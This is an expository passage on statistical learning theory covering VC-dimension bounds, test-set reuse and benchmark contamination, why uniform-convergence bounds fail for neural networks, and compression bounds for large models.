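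If some papayas are tasty, a threshold's mistakes are the papayas with softness at or below t that are not tasty and the tasty ones above t. The inequality no longer applies directly, but it can be used after a change of scale. Let softness lie strictly between 0 and 1, and let z be a papaya's softness if it is not tasty and its softness minus 1 if it is. The mistakes of threshold t are then exactly the papayas with z above t − 1 and at most t. Their frequency is the difference between two cumulative frequencies, so the gap is at most twice the largest deviation for rays. Allowing 2.5 percentage points for each end of the interval requires a sample of 2,952 papayas, still about a seventeenth of 51,000.

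This argument relies on thresholds forming a single ordered family, which most classes do not. Goldberg (1996), in *The Exact Sample Complexity of PAC-learning Problems with Unit VC Dimension*, found the exact number of examples required in the realizable setting for every class with d = 1, except trivial ones that can be learned from a single example. The number is ln δ / ln(1 − ε), rounded up. For ε = δ = 0.05 this is 59, the same minimum we found earlier by considering two points, one of them rare.

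The earlier argument with strips along the sides of a rectangle shows why 59 examples are enough for thresholds. The learner accepts everything up to the softest tasty fruit in the sample, so there is only one strip, just below the true threshold. It has probability ε, and all n fruits miss it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Goldberg's general proof shows that the inputs of any class with d = 1 can be ordered in a structure like one or two trees, on which a similar learner works. The bound with Π(2n) for ERM requires about 625 examples for the same guarantee. Goldberg calculated that a general bound with the best order of growth known at the time, which applies to a particular learner, requires more than 36 times the exact number.

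### Measured learning curves

In *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?* (1990), Cohn and Tesauro compared the bounds with experiments on tasks that a small network could solve perfectly. One pair of tasks used networks with 50 inputs and no hidden units, which are half-spaces with d = 51. In the "majority" task, every input was 0 or 1, and the correct answer was 1 if more than half the inputs were 1. In the "real-valued threshold" task, the inputs were numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct answer was 1 if their sum exceeded 25.

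For each sample size n from 40 to 500, in steps of 20, they trained twenty networks on random examples and tested each on 2,048 new ones. They discarded the runs that never fitted their training data, which were 3.8% of the runs on the majority task and 7.7% of the others. The average error fell exponentially with n on the majority task. On the real-valued task it fell as 1/n, the worst-case rate that theory predicts in the realizable setting.

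Cohn and Tesauro checked the two curves by generating artificial data from each fitted curve, with noise as large as their own measurement error. The majority results fitted the 1/n curve better than only 6% of the data sets generated from that curve, and fitted the exponential better than 40% of those generated from the exponential. For the real-valued results, the figures were 40% for 1/n and 14% for the exponential, so the evidence against the exponential there is weaker than the evidence against 1/n for majority. A harder pair of tasks, with 26 inputs and three hidden units, showed the same contrast for samples of 200 to 1,000, but the check could not distinguish the two curves for the task with binary inputs.

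Every measured curve was below the theoretical bounds, but for the real-valued tasks, a bound by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth was correct to within a small constant factor. That bound is for an optimal prediction method, and Cohn and Tesauro didn't know whether their training procedure was optimal. The largest samples for the half-spaces had about ten examples per dimension. At that size, the growth-function bound for rules with no training errors is still above 100%.

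Lin suggests that the VC bound is at least "similarly loose for all models", which would make it a fair way to compare them. Cohn and Tesauro's results are evidence against relying on this. Their two half-space tasks used the same kind of network and had the same d, but the bound was off by a roughly constant factor for one task and by a growing factor for the other.

Statistical theories of the time offered an explanation for the exponential curve. If every rule in a finite class of M rules is either perfect or has a true error of at least g, the probability that some imperfect rule fits all n examples is at most M·exp(−gn). With binary inputs the class is effectively finite, so such a g exists. But some half-spaces differ from the majority rule on just one of the 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, so g is 2⁻⁵⁰, and the bound is useless until n is above 10¹⁵. In their journal paper *How Tight Are the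 Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, Cohn and Tesauro (1992) reported no evidence of such a gap between perfect and imperfect rules in the tasks with exponential curves. They had suggested earlier that training might for some reason avoid the nearly perfect rules.

Holden and Niranjan (1995), in *On the Practical Applicability of VC Dimension Bounds*, asked whether the bounds could be used to decide how much data to collect. They used real data from a task in which vowels are recognised from their formant frequencies (the resonances of the vocal tract). Newer bounds that took the training algorithm into account predicted sample sizes much better than the early ones, but still had significant shortcomings. According to Goldberg's summary, they found that all the known upper bounds were too pessimistic.

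In *Making Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds accurate*, Bottou (2014) tried to find out which step of the proof loosens the bound most. He split 1,000 images of handwritten digits at random into 500 for training and 500 for testing. He did this 1,000 times, training the same network from the same starting weights each time. The median training error was 7.5% and the median test error was 14%. Because the network's VC dimension exceeds the number of images, the usual count includes all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of mistakes, and the resulting bound on the median test error is 125%.

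Bottou then counted only the patterns that the training procedure actually produces on some split. The bound would match the observed errors if there were 62 of them. He stopped after 18,000 splits, each of which had given a different pattern, and estimated that there are probably more than 100 million. Even 100 million patterns would give a bound of about 22%, because the number enters the bound only through its logarithm. Two patterns typically differed on only about 75 of the 1,000 images, compared with about 180 for random patterns with the same number of mistakes. A bound that counted clusters of similar patterns came within a factor of two of the observed test error. This method takes thousands of training runs, so it is useful for diagnosing the theory but is not a practical substitute for a test set.

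### The worst distribution moves

The bounds can understate how fast the error falls on a fixed distribution, because the worst distribution changes with n. Suppose a class has two rules, with true errors of 10% and 20%. ERM picks the worse rule only if it makes no more mistakes on the sample than the better one. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most exp(−n/200), which is 0.7% for 1,000 examples and 0.005% for 2,000. A worst-case analysis doesn't show this exponential decline, because the worst case at each n is a different pair of rules, whose errors differ by only about 1/√n.

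Hanneke and Xu determined how fast ERM's expected excess error falls in the agnostic setting when the distribution stays fixed as n grows. For every finite class, it falls exponentially. For an infinite class of finite VC dimension, it falls faster than 1/√n, but no single faster rate holds for all distributions. For a class of infinite VC dimension, it can fall arbitrarily slowly. The uniform theory gives a rate of 1/√n in both of the first two cases.

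These results explain why learning often goes better than the bounds suggest, but they don't give a learner a usable number. Their constants depend on properties of the distribution that the learner doesn't know, such as the 10-point difference between the two rules.

### Holding papayas back

Most practitioners instead get their number by holding back some of the examples, training on the rest and counting the finished rule's mistakes on the examples they held back. The rule doesn't depend on those examples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it as to any rule fixed in advance, whatever the VC dimension or training method.

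By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured error on 10,000 held-out examples is within 1.4 percentage points of the true error with 95% confidence. With 50,000 examples, it is within 0.6 points. Exact binomial intervals are narrower. For 10,000 examples, they are at most about ±1 point wide on either side, and about ±0.4 points when the error is near 5%.

Held-out examples don't help to train the rule. Seldin points out that holding out a single example gives an unbiased estimate of the error, but one that is always 0 or 1, while holding out all but one gives a precise estimate of the error of a rule trained on one example, which is useless. He also advises shuffling the data before splitting them, in case they are in a meaningful order, such as alphabetical. For product reviews sorted by date, however, it may be better to train on the older ones and test on the newer ones, to see how much the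 error changes over time.

If several models are fixed before anyone sees the held-out data, the union bound gives a margin that holds for all of them at once. The table shows this margin at 95% confidence.

| Models fixed in advance | 10,000 test examples | 50,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.4 points | ±0.6 points |
| 100 | ±2.0 | ±0.9 |
| 1,000 | ±2.3 | ±1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | ±3.0 | ±1.3 |

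Uniform convergence is also useful for choices made on held-out data. Suppose a trained model gives each email a score, and an analyst uses 10,000 held-out emails to choose the cut-off above which an email counts as spam. There are infinitely many possible cut-offs, but the argument for labelled thresholds covers them all with a margin of ±2.7 points, compared with ±10.7 points from the 1971 inequality. The more precisely we describe what the analyst chose using the held-out emails, the smaller the class the bound has to cover.

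### When each model depends on the last score

In practice people look at one model's test score before building the next, so the list of models depends on the test data. We can still use the union bound if the analyst follows a fixed strategy, by applying it to every model that the strategy might submit.

Suppose the analyst learns only whether each submission scored above 50%, which is one bit. The first model is fixed, the second depends on one bit, the third on two bits, and so on. A strategy with k submissions therefore has fewer than 2ᵏ possible models, and the list of them is fixed before anyone draws the test data. With 10,000 test examples, the margin is 6.0 points for 100 submissions and 18.7 points for 1,000. If the analyst instead learns the exact number of mistakes, each answer has 10,001 possible values, and the margin for 100 submissions is 21 points.

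Margins of this size are reasonable, because an analyst who learns only one bit from each submission can still greatly inflate a test score. For example, an analyst could submit each of the 1,000 coin-tossing guessers described earlier, keep those that score above 50% and reverse the predictions of the others. On average, the resulting models are right on 50.4% of the test examples. Their majority vote combines these 1,000 small advantages on the same test examples and scores about 60%, although its true accuracy is 50%. Picking the best of the 1,000 guessers would have given a score of about 51.6%.

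The organisers of a competition can limit the damage by revealing less. Suppose they announce only whether each submission sets a new record, and close the competition after 20 records. A history of 1,000 submissions is then determined by which submissions set the records. The number of ways to choose at most 20 of the 1,000 is the same sum of binomial coefficients as in Sauer's lemma, and the margin falls from 18.7 points to about 7.

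### New photographs for old benchmarks

By the late 2010s, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 categories). If the theory's warning about reusing test sets applied to ordinary research, the published scores should have greatly overstated the classifiers' accuracy on new images.

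Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) by collecting new images for CIFAR-10, and found that accuracy dropped by 4 to 10 points. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they extended the test to both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They drew new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions and built test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

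They split the difference between a model's error on the old test set and on the new one into three parts:

- the adaptivity gap, between the error on the old test set and the true error on the old distribution
- the distribution gap, between the true errors on the old and new distributions
- the ordinary generalisation gap on the new test set, which nobody had used before.

The third part is too small to explain the drops, since the margin for 10,000 images is ±1 point at 95% confidence and ±2 points at 99.99%. One model's scores aren't enough to separate the other two parts, so Recht and colleagues compared many models. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with 1.69 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.11 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Newer models would have gained little on the new images if years of tuning had mostly fitted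 the old ones.

| Model | Old test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| Best CIFAR-10 network | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| Best ImageNet network | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| AlexNet on ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they selected only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the ImageNet models recovered almost exactly their original accuracy. The random-features result also supports this conclusion, because Recht and colleagues wrote that classifier themselves and it still lost more accuracy than the heavily tuned networks did. The slopes are weaker evidence, because harder images could by themselves increase the differences between models and so hide a small adaptivity gap, though a large one is unlikely.

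*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that so much reuse did so little harm partly because the image classifiers of the time made very similar mistakes. The difference between two models' scores depends only on the examples that one gets right and the other wrong. If two models differ in this way on 5% of images, the chance error in the difference between their scores on 10,000 images has a standard deviation of at most 0.22 points. For two models that each get 25% of images wrong, independently of each other, it is 0.61 points. Testing a thousand similar models therefore gives fewer chances of a lucky high score than testing a thousand models that guess at random.

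Similar models can still show progress, since two that are 85% similar can differ by 15 points in accuracy. Higher accuracy also allows a test set to be reused more, because the scores of accurate models vary less. But similarity is a property of the models people happened to submit. The paper leaves open how to turn it into a reliable bound, and its results would not protect a test set against the analyst who uses the majority vote.

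### What voids the number

Every margin so far, from the 1971 inequality to the held-out set, assumes that the examples are independent draws from the distribution on which the rule will be used. *The State of Tight Bounds*, a blog post about bounds that nearly work in practice, calls the independence assumption a significant limitation because it is often hard to believe for natural learning problems. Bottou adds that no statistical test can establish that a set of examples is independent and identically distributed.

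Dependence between examples reduces the effective sample size. Suppose a test set of 10,000 photographs consists of 1,000 scenes, each photographed ten times in quick succession, and a model gets all ten pictures of a scene right or all ten wrong. The effective sample size is then 1,000, so the margin is ±4.3 points instead of ±1.4. If photographs of the same scene are in both the training set and the test set, the estimate is also biased, because the model was trained on some of the scenes used to test it.

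Contamination is the general form of this problem. A language model trained on web text may have seen the questions and answers of a public benchmark during training. Suppose a model answers 60% of new questions correctly but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the benchmark. Its score is then 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%. With 10,000 questions, the usual calculation gives 68% ± 1.4 points, which excludes the true accuracy of 60%. Adding more questions of the same kind would narrow the interval but leave it centred near 68%.

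If the distribution changes, the guarantee still holds for the old distribution but doesn't cover the new one. For the best CIFAR-10 network, the 95% interval for accuracy was 98.1–98.6% on the old test set and 94.5–96.4% on the new one. Both intervals could be correct for their own source of images. Someone who used the old result to predict the new one would have expected an error of 1.6% and found 4.5%, even though Recht and colleagues had tried hard to repeat the original procedure. In general, the true error can change by as much as the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions assign to any event. That difference can't be measured from the test data alone, because they come from the old distribution.

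### Checking a bound

Before relying on a bound or a test score, a reader can check a few things:

- Put in the actual n, d and δ. A limit on the error that is no better than always guessing the commonest label is useless.
- Find out what the bound covers: one rule, a list or a whole class. Whoever chose the rule must have fixed the class or list before seeing the data in the formula.
- If the number comes from a test set, ask how many models people tried on it and what they learned after each attempt.
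- Count independent units, such as patients or scenes, instead of rows in the file.
- Search the training data for copies and near-copies of the test examples.
- Compare the source of the test data with the place where the rule will be used. If they differ, collect a few hundred fresh examples there.

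## Why do the bounds say nothing about most neural networks?

To apply the bounds to a neural network, we need its VC dimension. A network computes its answer in layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of numbers from earlier layers, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If there are two labels, the sign of the last unit's sum decides between them. Training adjusts the weights and constants, so the hypothesis class has one rule for each setting of them.

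Let W be the number of weights and constants, and let L, without an argument, be the number of layers. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of any ReLU network of this size is between

c·WL·ln(W/L) and C·WL·ln W

for some constants c and C. In practice L is far smaller than W, so the two limits agree up to a constant factor. A half-space has a VC dimension of one per weight, but a deep network can have much more than that. The lower limit comes from a specially designed network of each size, and other networks with the same W and L may have a smaller VC dimension.

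### Counting sign patterns

For the upper limit, we fix n inputs and treat the weights as the variables. The main tool is a relative of Sauer's lemma: n polynomials of degree at most r in k ≤ n variables can have at most 2(2enr/k)ᵏ different combinations of signs. We apply it one layer at a time:

1. In the first layer, each unit's sum for a given input is a linear function of the weights. The signs of these sums determine which units output zero for which inputs. The lemma limits the number of sign combinations, so it limits the number of regions into which they divide the space of all weights.
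2. Within one region, each first-layer unit either passes on its sum for a given input or outputs zero. The sums in the second layer are therefore polynomials of degree at most 2, and their signs divide each region further.
3. The same step works for every later layer, and in layer i the sums have degree at most i.
4. In each of the final regions, the network's output for each input is a polynomial of degree at most L, and the lemma limits the number of labellings.

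Multiplying these numbers gives Π(n) ≤ (4eLn)^(WL) once n is at least WL. If the network shatters n points, then 2ⁿ ≤ (4eLn)^(WL), so n is at most of order WL·ln W. The factor L arises because a weight near the input affects the sums in every later layer. If each unit could output only 0 or 1, the sums in a layer would depend only on that layer's weights, and the VC dimension would be of order W·ln W at any depth.

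The proof of the lower limit stores labels in the binary digits of the network's weights, as the sine wave example stored them in the digits of one number. The first layer picks out one weight, and the later layers read its digits a few at a time. A deeper network can read more digits, so it can store more labels in each weight.

A small network with one hidden layer of 512 units and a single output has about 1.2 million weights if its inputs are colour images of 28 by 28 pixels. The full formula of Bartlett and colleagues limits its VC dimension, d, to about 38 million. If we know only this upper limit on d, the 1971 inequality needs 1.7 billion images, or 44 per dimension, before it limits the gap to less than 1.

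### A bound of 333 percentage points

The true VC dimension might be much smaller than this upper limit, but it is often still too large for a useful bound. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) gives a network with one hidden layer and 2n + k weights that can produce any labels on any n distinct inputs with k coordinates each. Of these weights, k project the inputs onto a line, at different positions x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. The j-th hidden unit has a threshold bⱼ below xⱼ and, for j > 1, above xⱼ₋₁. It outputs x − bⱼ above the threshold and zero below it. We then choose the output weights in order. The first makes the output correct at x₁. The second unit is zero at x₁, so its weight can correct the output at x₂ without changing the output at x₁, and so on up to xₙ.

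Shattering 2n = 100,000 images of 2,352 numbers each therefore takes only 202,352 weights. If a class can shatter 2n points, as any class of infinite VC dimension can, the 1971 bound on the gap is above √(16·ln 2), or about 3.33, whatever n is. So collecting more data doesn't help if the network grows in step with the sample.

### Training on random labels

This construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it would by replacing every label in a training set with a random one, leaving the images and training settings unchanged. They used 50,000 training images from CIFAR-10 and about 1.28 million from ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights. The table gives accuracies without regularisation (techniques that discourage complicated rules, such as penalising large weights).

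| Network | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 99.5% | 59.8% | 95.2% | 0.1% |

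Training took longer on random labels, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

Regularisation doesn't account for the difference between true and random labels. Test accuracy on the true labels rose with regularisation, from 85.8% to 89.1% for the small Inception network and from 59.8% to 77.8% on ImageNet. But the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of its random labels with two kinds of regularisation. One exception was the small AlexNet, which failed to fit random labels when training penalised large weights.

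The two runs of the small Inception network, one with true labels and one with random labels, had the same images, sample size and architecture, and both reached zero training error. A bound that depends only on these things is the same for both runs. With random labels the true error is 90%, so a valid bound on the gap between training error and true error must be at least 90 percentage points. It is therefore at least that large for the run with true labels, where the test error was about 14%.

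The random-label run also gives a lower bound on the VC dimension. If we merge the ten categories into two groups of five, each random label becomes a fair coin toss. A network that could produce at most 5% of the possible labellings of the 50,000 images would have had at most a 5% chance of fitting these labels. Since the network did fit them, we can be 95% confident that it can produce more than 5% of the labellings, and by Sauer's lemma its VC dimension is at least about 24,800. At 44 examples per dimension, the 1971 inequality would require more than a million images.

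Rademacher complexity doesn't give a better result, because with two labels, matching random signs is the same task as fitting random labels. If a class fits random labels with an average training error of η, its Rademacher complexity on that sample is at least 1/2 − η, out of a maximum of 1/2. (Zhang and colleagues compute the complexity from ±1 labels instead of mistakes, so their maximum is 1.) For ImageNet, with the 1,000 categories merged into two groups, η is at most 4.8%, so the complexity is at least about 0.45. The bound adds twice the complexity to the training error, which is at least about 90 percentage points.

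A better proof can't fix this if the class can produce every labelling of 2n examples, because some rule then gets every example in the real sample right and every example in the ghost sample wrong. Its error is 0 on one sample and 1 on the other, so its true error must differ from one of these by at least 1/2, as in the argument about VC entropy. Since the two samples have the same distribution, the probability is at least 1/2 that a single sample has a rule with a gap this large between its true error and its sample error. Any bound for the whole class that holds with probability above 1/2 must therefore allow a gap of at least 1/2.

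One response is that training effectively uses only a small, simple part of the class. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random labels are evidence against this. If that part were simple, training error would be close to true error, so a network trained on random labels, with a true error of 90%, would also have a high training error. But the rules that training finds could depend on the labels, and might form a small class when the labels are real.

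Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) point out in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* that decision trees can also fit random labels, but need to grow larger to do so. The Occam bound allows a larger gap between training and test error for a larger tree, so it can distinguish a tree fitted to random labels from one fitted to real labels. A network has the same number of weights whatever the labels, so researchers looked for another measure of size, usually one based on how large the weights are.

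### Bounds that grew with the sample

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested two bounds of this kind on networks that classify handwritten digits. Both bounds multiply the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. They also include a measure of how far training moved the weights from their random starting values, and they divide by √n. Nagarajan and Kolter trained the networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on one small batch of examples after another, and stopped once 99% of the training examples were on the right side of the boundary by a fixed margin.

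With batches of one example, the test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), but the bounds grew in proportion to n^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as much data makes the test error 3.3 times smaller and the bounds 6.6 times larger. The product of the stretching factors grew in proportion to n, and the distance from the starting weights grew in proportion to n^0.4. This growth outweighed the division by √n.

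The growth depended on the training settings. With batches of 32, the bounds fell like n^(−0.23), still more slowly than the test error, which fell like n^(−0.44). For a fixed sample of 16,384 examples, larger batches reduced the bounds by a factor of roughly 100 while the test error rose slightly. Even a valid bound explains the test error poorly if the two move in opposite directions.

### A sample and its mirror image

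These results might only mean that the bounds used the wrong measure of size. Nagarajan and Kolter asked how good a uniform convergence bound could be with the smallest possible class, which contains only the rules that training produces on typical samples. They constructed a linear example in which uniform convergence fails even for this class.

Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the simplest version, each input has one informative coordinate, equal to 2y/√n, and D noise coordinates, which are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 32/D. The learner starts with all weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent, which sets the weights to the sum of y times the input over the n training examples. The informative coordinate gets the weight 2√n. The noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

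A linear rule is right on an example if y times its weighted sum is positive. Call this product the score. For n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the scores are as follows:

- The informative coordinate always contributes 2√n · 2/√n = 4.
- On a training example, the noise also contributes its own squared length, about 32, because the weights contain a copy of it. The score is about 36, so the training error is zero.
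- On a new example, the noise is unrelated to the weights and contributes a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation of about 1. The score is usually between 2 and 6, and the rule is wrong about 0.004% of the time.
- Now reverse the sign of all the noise in a training example but keep its label. The score is about 4 − 32 = −28, so the rule is wrong.

The rule therefore misclassifies every example in the mirror image of its training sample. Since the noise is symmetric around zero, the mirror image is as likely to be drawn as the original.

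A uniform bound may fail with probability δ, so we may discard any set of samples with total probability δ. We then find the largest difference between true and empirical error when any rule learned from a remaining sample is tested on any remaining sample. Take δ = 0.05 and draw a sample at random. Four problems can occur, each with probability at most 5%: we discarded the sample, we discarded its mirror image, the rule learned from the sample has an unusually high true error, or that rule classifies some of the mirror image correctly. At least 80% of samples avoid all four. For any of these, the learned rule has a true error near 0 but an empirical error of 1 on the mirror image, which we kept.

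We can't avoid this by discarding the mirror images, because every sample is the mirror image of another. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that for any ε > 0 and δ < 1/4, if D is large enough compared with n, the learned rule's true error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, but no two-sided uniform convergence bound can be smaller than 1 − ε. This holds even if every rule in the class has a true error below ε. Knowing more about how gradient descent behaves in this example can't improve the bound, because the class already contains only its outputs.

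Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in an ordinary ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The network had to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. They trained it on n points, with n between about 4,000 and 65,000, and the test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which gives an equally likely sample, and the network got all of these points wrong. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny distortions around the training points. Their evidence is how these examples behave, and they didn't prove the conjecture for networks trained on real images.

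### What the theorem covers

Later descriptions of the result are often broader than the theorem. The abstract of Nagarajan's doctoral thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), omits the word "two-sided" and states that any uniform convergence bound is vacuous in the examples. Chatterjee and Zielinski describe the original paper as a strong argument that any method based on uniform convergence is unlikely to explain generalisation. The original paper limits the theorem to two-sided bounds and adds that uniform convergence may still work if training includes explicit regularisation.

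The restriction to two-sided bounds matters because the rule in the mirror argument looks worse on the mirrored sample than it is, with an empirical error of 1 and a true error close to 0. A learner needs protection from rules that look better than they are. In the four-line argument for ERM, only the first line has to hold for every rule, and it requires only that the true error not exceed the empirical error by much. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, conclude that the mirror argument is "not meaningful for one-sided bounds". If every rule in a class has a true error of at most ε, then no rule's true error can exceed its empirical error by more than ε.

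That one-sided bound is true, but it is circular as an explanation because we have to know that the true errors are small before we can state it. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing methods in effect bound both directions, and that making them one-sided isn't easy. The ghost sample argument shows the difficulty, because it replaces the true error with the error on a ghost sample. The class contains a rule, learned from the ghost sample's mirror image, that gets the whole ghost sample wrong but makes almost no mistakes on the real sample. Its two empirical errors therefore differ by nearly 1, even though its true error is tiny.

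### A stand-in for the learned rule

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, keep the two-sided bound but apply it to a different rule. For any stand-in rule g, the gap of the learned rule ĥ is the sum of three differences:

L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ) = [L(ĥ) − L(g)] + [L(g) − L̂(g)] + [L̂(g) − L̂(ĥ)].

Uniform convergence only has to control the middle term. The stand-in can depend less closely on the sample than ĥ does, but it then makes more training errors.

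Their main example is a simpler version of the mirror construction. Each input is a string of 40 bits, and the correct label depends on whether more than half of the bits are 1. The learned rule is wrong only on the inputs made by flipping every bit of a training input. With 1,000 training examples, its true error is at most 1,000/2⁴⁰, or about one in a billion. But it gets essentially the whole flipped sample wrong, so two-sided uniform convergence fails.

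To build the stand-in, Negrea and colleagues average the learned rule over all possible values of the first 20 bits of every training input. The stand-in misclassifies an input in the flipped sample only about once in a million times. The gaps are small across the whole class of stand-ins, and the bound on the original rule's expected gap is about 0.7%, which is far above the true value but no longer vacuous. Averaging over more bits makes the bound smaller, but averaging over everything makes the stand-in independent of the sample, and the decomposition is then a tautology.

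The choice of stand-in determines how much uniform convergence explains in this approach. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, we could choose the rule with all noise weights set to zero. With one informative coordinate, this rule is the same for every sample and makes no errors. The middle and last differences are then zero, and the first, L(ĥ) − L(g), is the whole gap. We have to bound it by a direct calculation with Gaussians, so uniform convergence contributes nothing.

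### Only the rules that fit

Zhou and colleagues restrict the class instead. They study linear regression, where the learner predicts a number, such as a papaya's sugar content, and the error is the squared difference from the true value. The values contain random noise of variance σ², so no rule can have a true error below σ². Each papaya has a few informative features and a very large number of uninformative "junk" features with tiny values.

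With so many features, infinitely many rules fit the training data exactly, noise included. The learner picks the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights, which is also where gradient descent ends up if it starts from zero. The junk features absorb the noise in the training values but hardly affect predictions for new papayas. As the sample grows, the true error of this rule tends to σ², the best possible. Zhou and colleagues compare three ways of trying to prove this by uniform convergence:

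- Over all rules with a norm no larger than the learned rule's, the expected largest gap grows without limit.
- Over only the rules that the learner produces on typical samples, the two-sided bound is at least 3σ². The rule learned from the mirrored sample predicts the noise with the wrong sign, so its error on the original sample is (2)²σ² = 4σ², while its true error is σ².
- Over rules that fit the sample exactly and have a norm at most α times the smallest possible, the largest true error tends to α²σ².

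The last of these works because the class excludes the mirrored rules, which don't fit the sample. It also covers learners that don't reach the smallest norm. If a rule's norm is 10% too large, its true error is at most 21% above the best possible. We used the same restriction to rules with no training errors in the realizable setting, where it reduced the sample size for lines from 128,000 to 1,500, but here no perfect rule exists.

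Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended this to linear regression with any Gaussian inputs. With high probability, every rule that fits n examples exactly and has a norm of at most B (where B² limits the sum of squared weights) has a true error of at most

(1 + γ) · B² · (expected squared length of an input) / n,

where γ tends to zero as n grows, provided B is at least the norm of the best rule. With suitably scaled junk features, the smallest B² is about σ²n/λ and the expected squared length is about λ, where λ is the total variance of the junk features. The bound is therefore close to σ², as it should be.

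The constant in front has to be almost exactly 1, because a bound twice as large would have the right order of growth but would never show that the error tends to σ². The best earlier result of this form for general data had a factor of 200,000·(log n)³. Koehler and colleagues' most general theorem still applies only from about 13,000 examples for δ = 0.05, because of the constant they prove for it.

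Koehler and colleagues' proof assumes Gaussian inputs, and they leave other distributions open. It is less clear whether a small norm also explains the success of neural networks. Zhang and colleagues fitted handwritten digits exactly with a minimum-norm linear rule on transformed images, and got a test error of 1.2%. Better preprocessing halved the error to 0.6%, although the norm rose from about 220 to 390. They conclude that the norm doesn't predict generalisation. But this comparison doesn't test Koehler and colleagues' formula, because the formula also contains the length of the inputs, which preprocessing changes.

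In 2026, Ebtekar and colleagues wrote that whether explanations based on uniform convergence apply to practical neural networks "remains unclear after much investigation". They cite the results of Zhang and colleagues and of Nagarajan and Kolter as evidence against. Their evidence in favour includes non-vacuous bounds for compressed or randomised networks.

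## What kinds of bound can say something about a large model?

A bound for a whole class has to allow for the worst rule in it, even if no training run would return that rule. The alternative is an allowance that depends on the rule the learner chose. In the Occam bound, for example, the allowance for a rule h with weight π(h) is √(ln(1/(π(h)δ))/(2n)). The class can then be as large as we like, provided training ends at a rule with a reasonably large weight.

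### Counting bits

For neural networks, we again set π(h) by description length, so a network stored in a file of b bits gets 2^(−b). With probability at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

This is a compression bound. For long files the term ln(1/δ) hardly matters, so the allowance is about √(b ln 2/(2n)), which depends only on the number of bits per example. At 2.9 bits per example the allowance reaches 1 and the bound is vacuous. To keep the allowance within 5 percentage points, the file can have at most one bit per 139 examples.

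The small image network from the last section has about 1.2 million weights and 50,000 training images. If each weight takes 32 bits, the file has 38.4 million bits, or 768 per image, and the allowance is about 1,630 percentage points. Even at one bit per weight, the allowance would be 288 points.

A much larger model can have a better bound. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion weights, to turn questions into database queries. Their change to the weights fits in a file of 7,987 bits, about one kilobyte. With 2,544,390 questions in the training set, the allowance is 3.3 points.

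The four billion original weights don't add to the file's size because they were fixed before anyone looked at the sample. Someone who already has the original model needs only the one-kilobyte file to rebuild the new one. The bound holds only if the original model doesn't depend on the sample, so it would fail if the developers had trained that model on the same questions.

A compression bound can also distinguish true labels from random ones, which no bound for the whole class can do. Random labels in ten categories for 50,000 images contain about 166,000 bits of information. Whatever code we fix in advance, a network that reproduces all of them therefore almost always needs a file of about that length or more, which makes the allowance at least 107 points. A network that fits the true labels may need a much shorter file, because those labels are related to the images.

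### Prior, posterior and divergence

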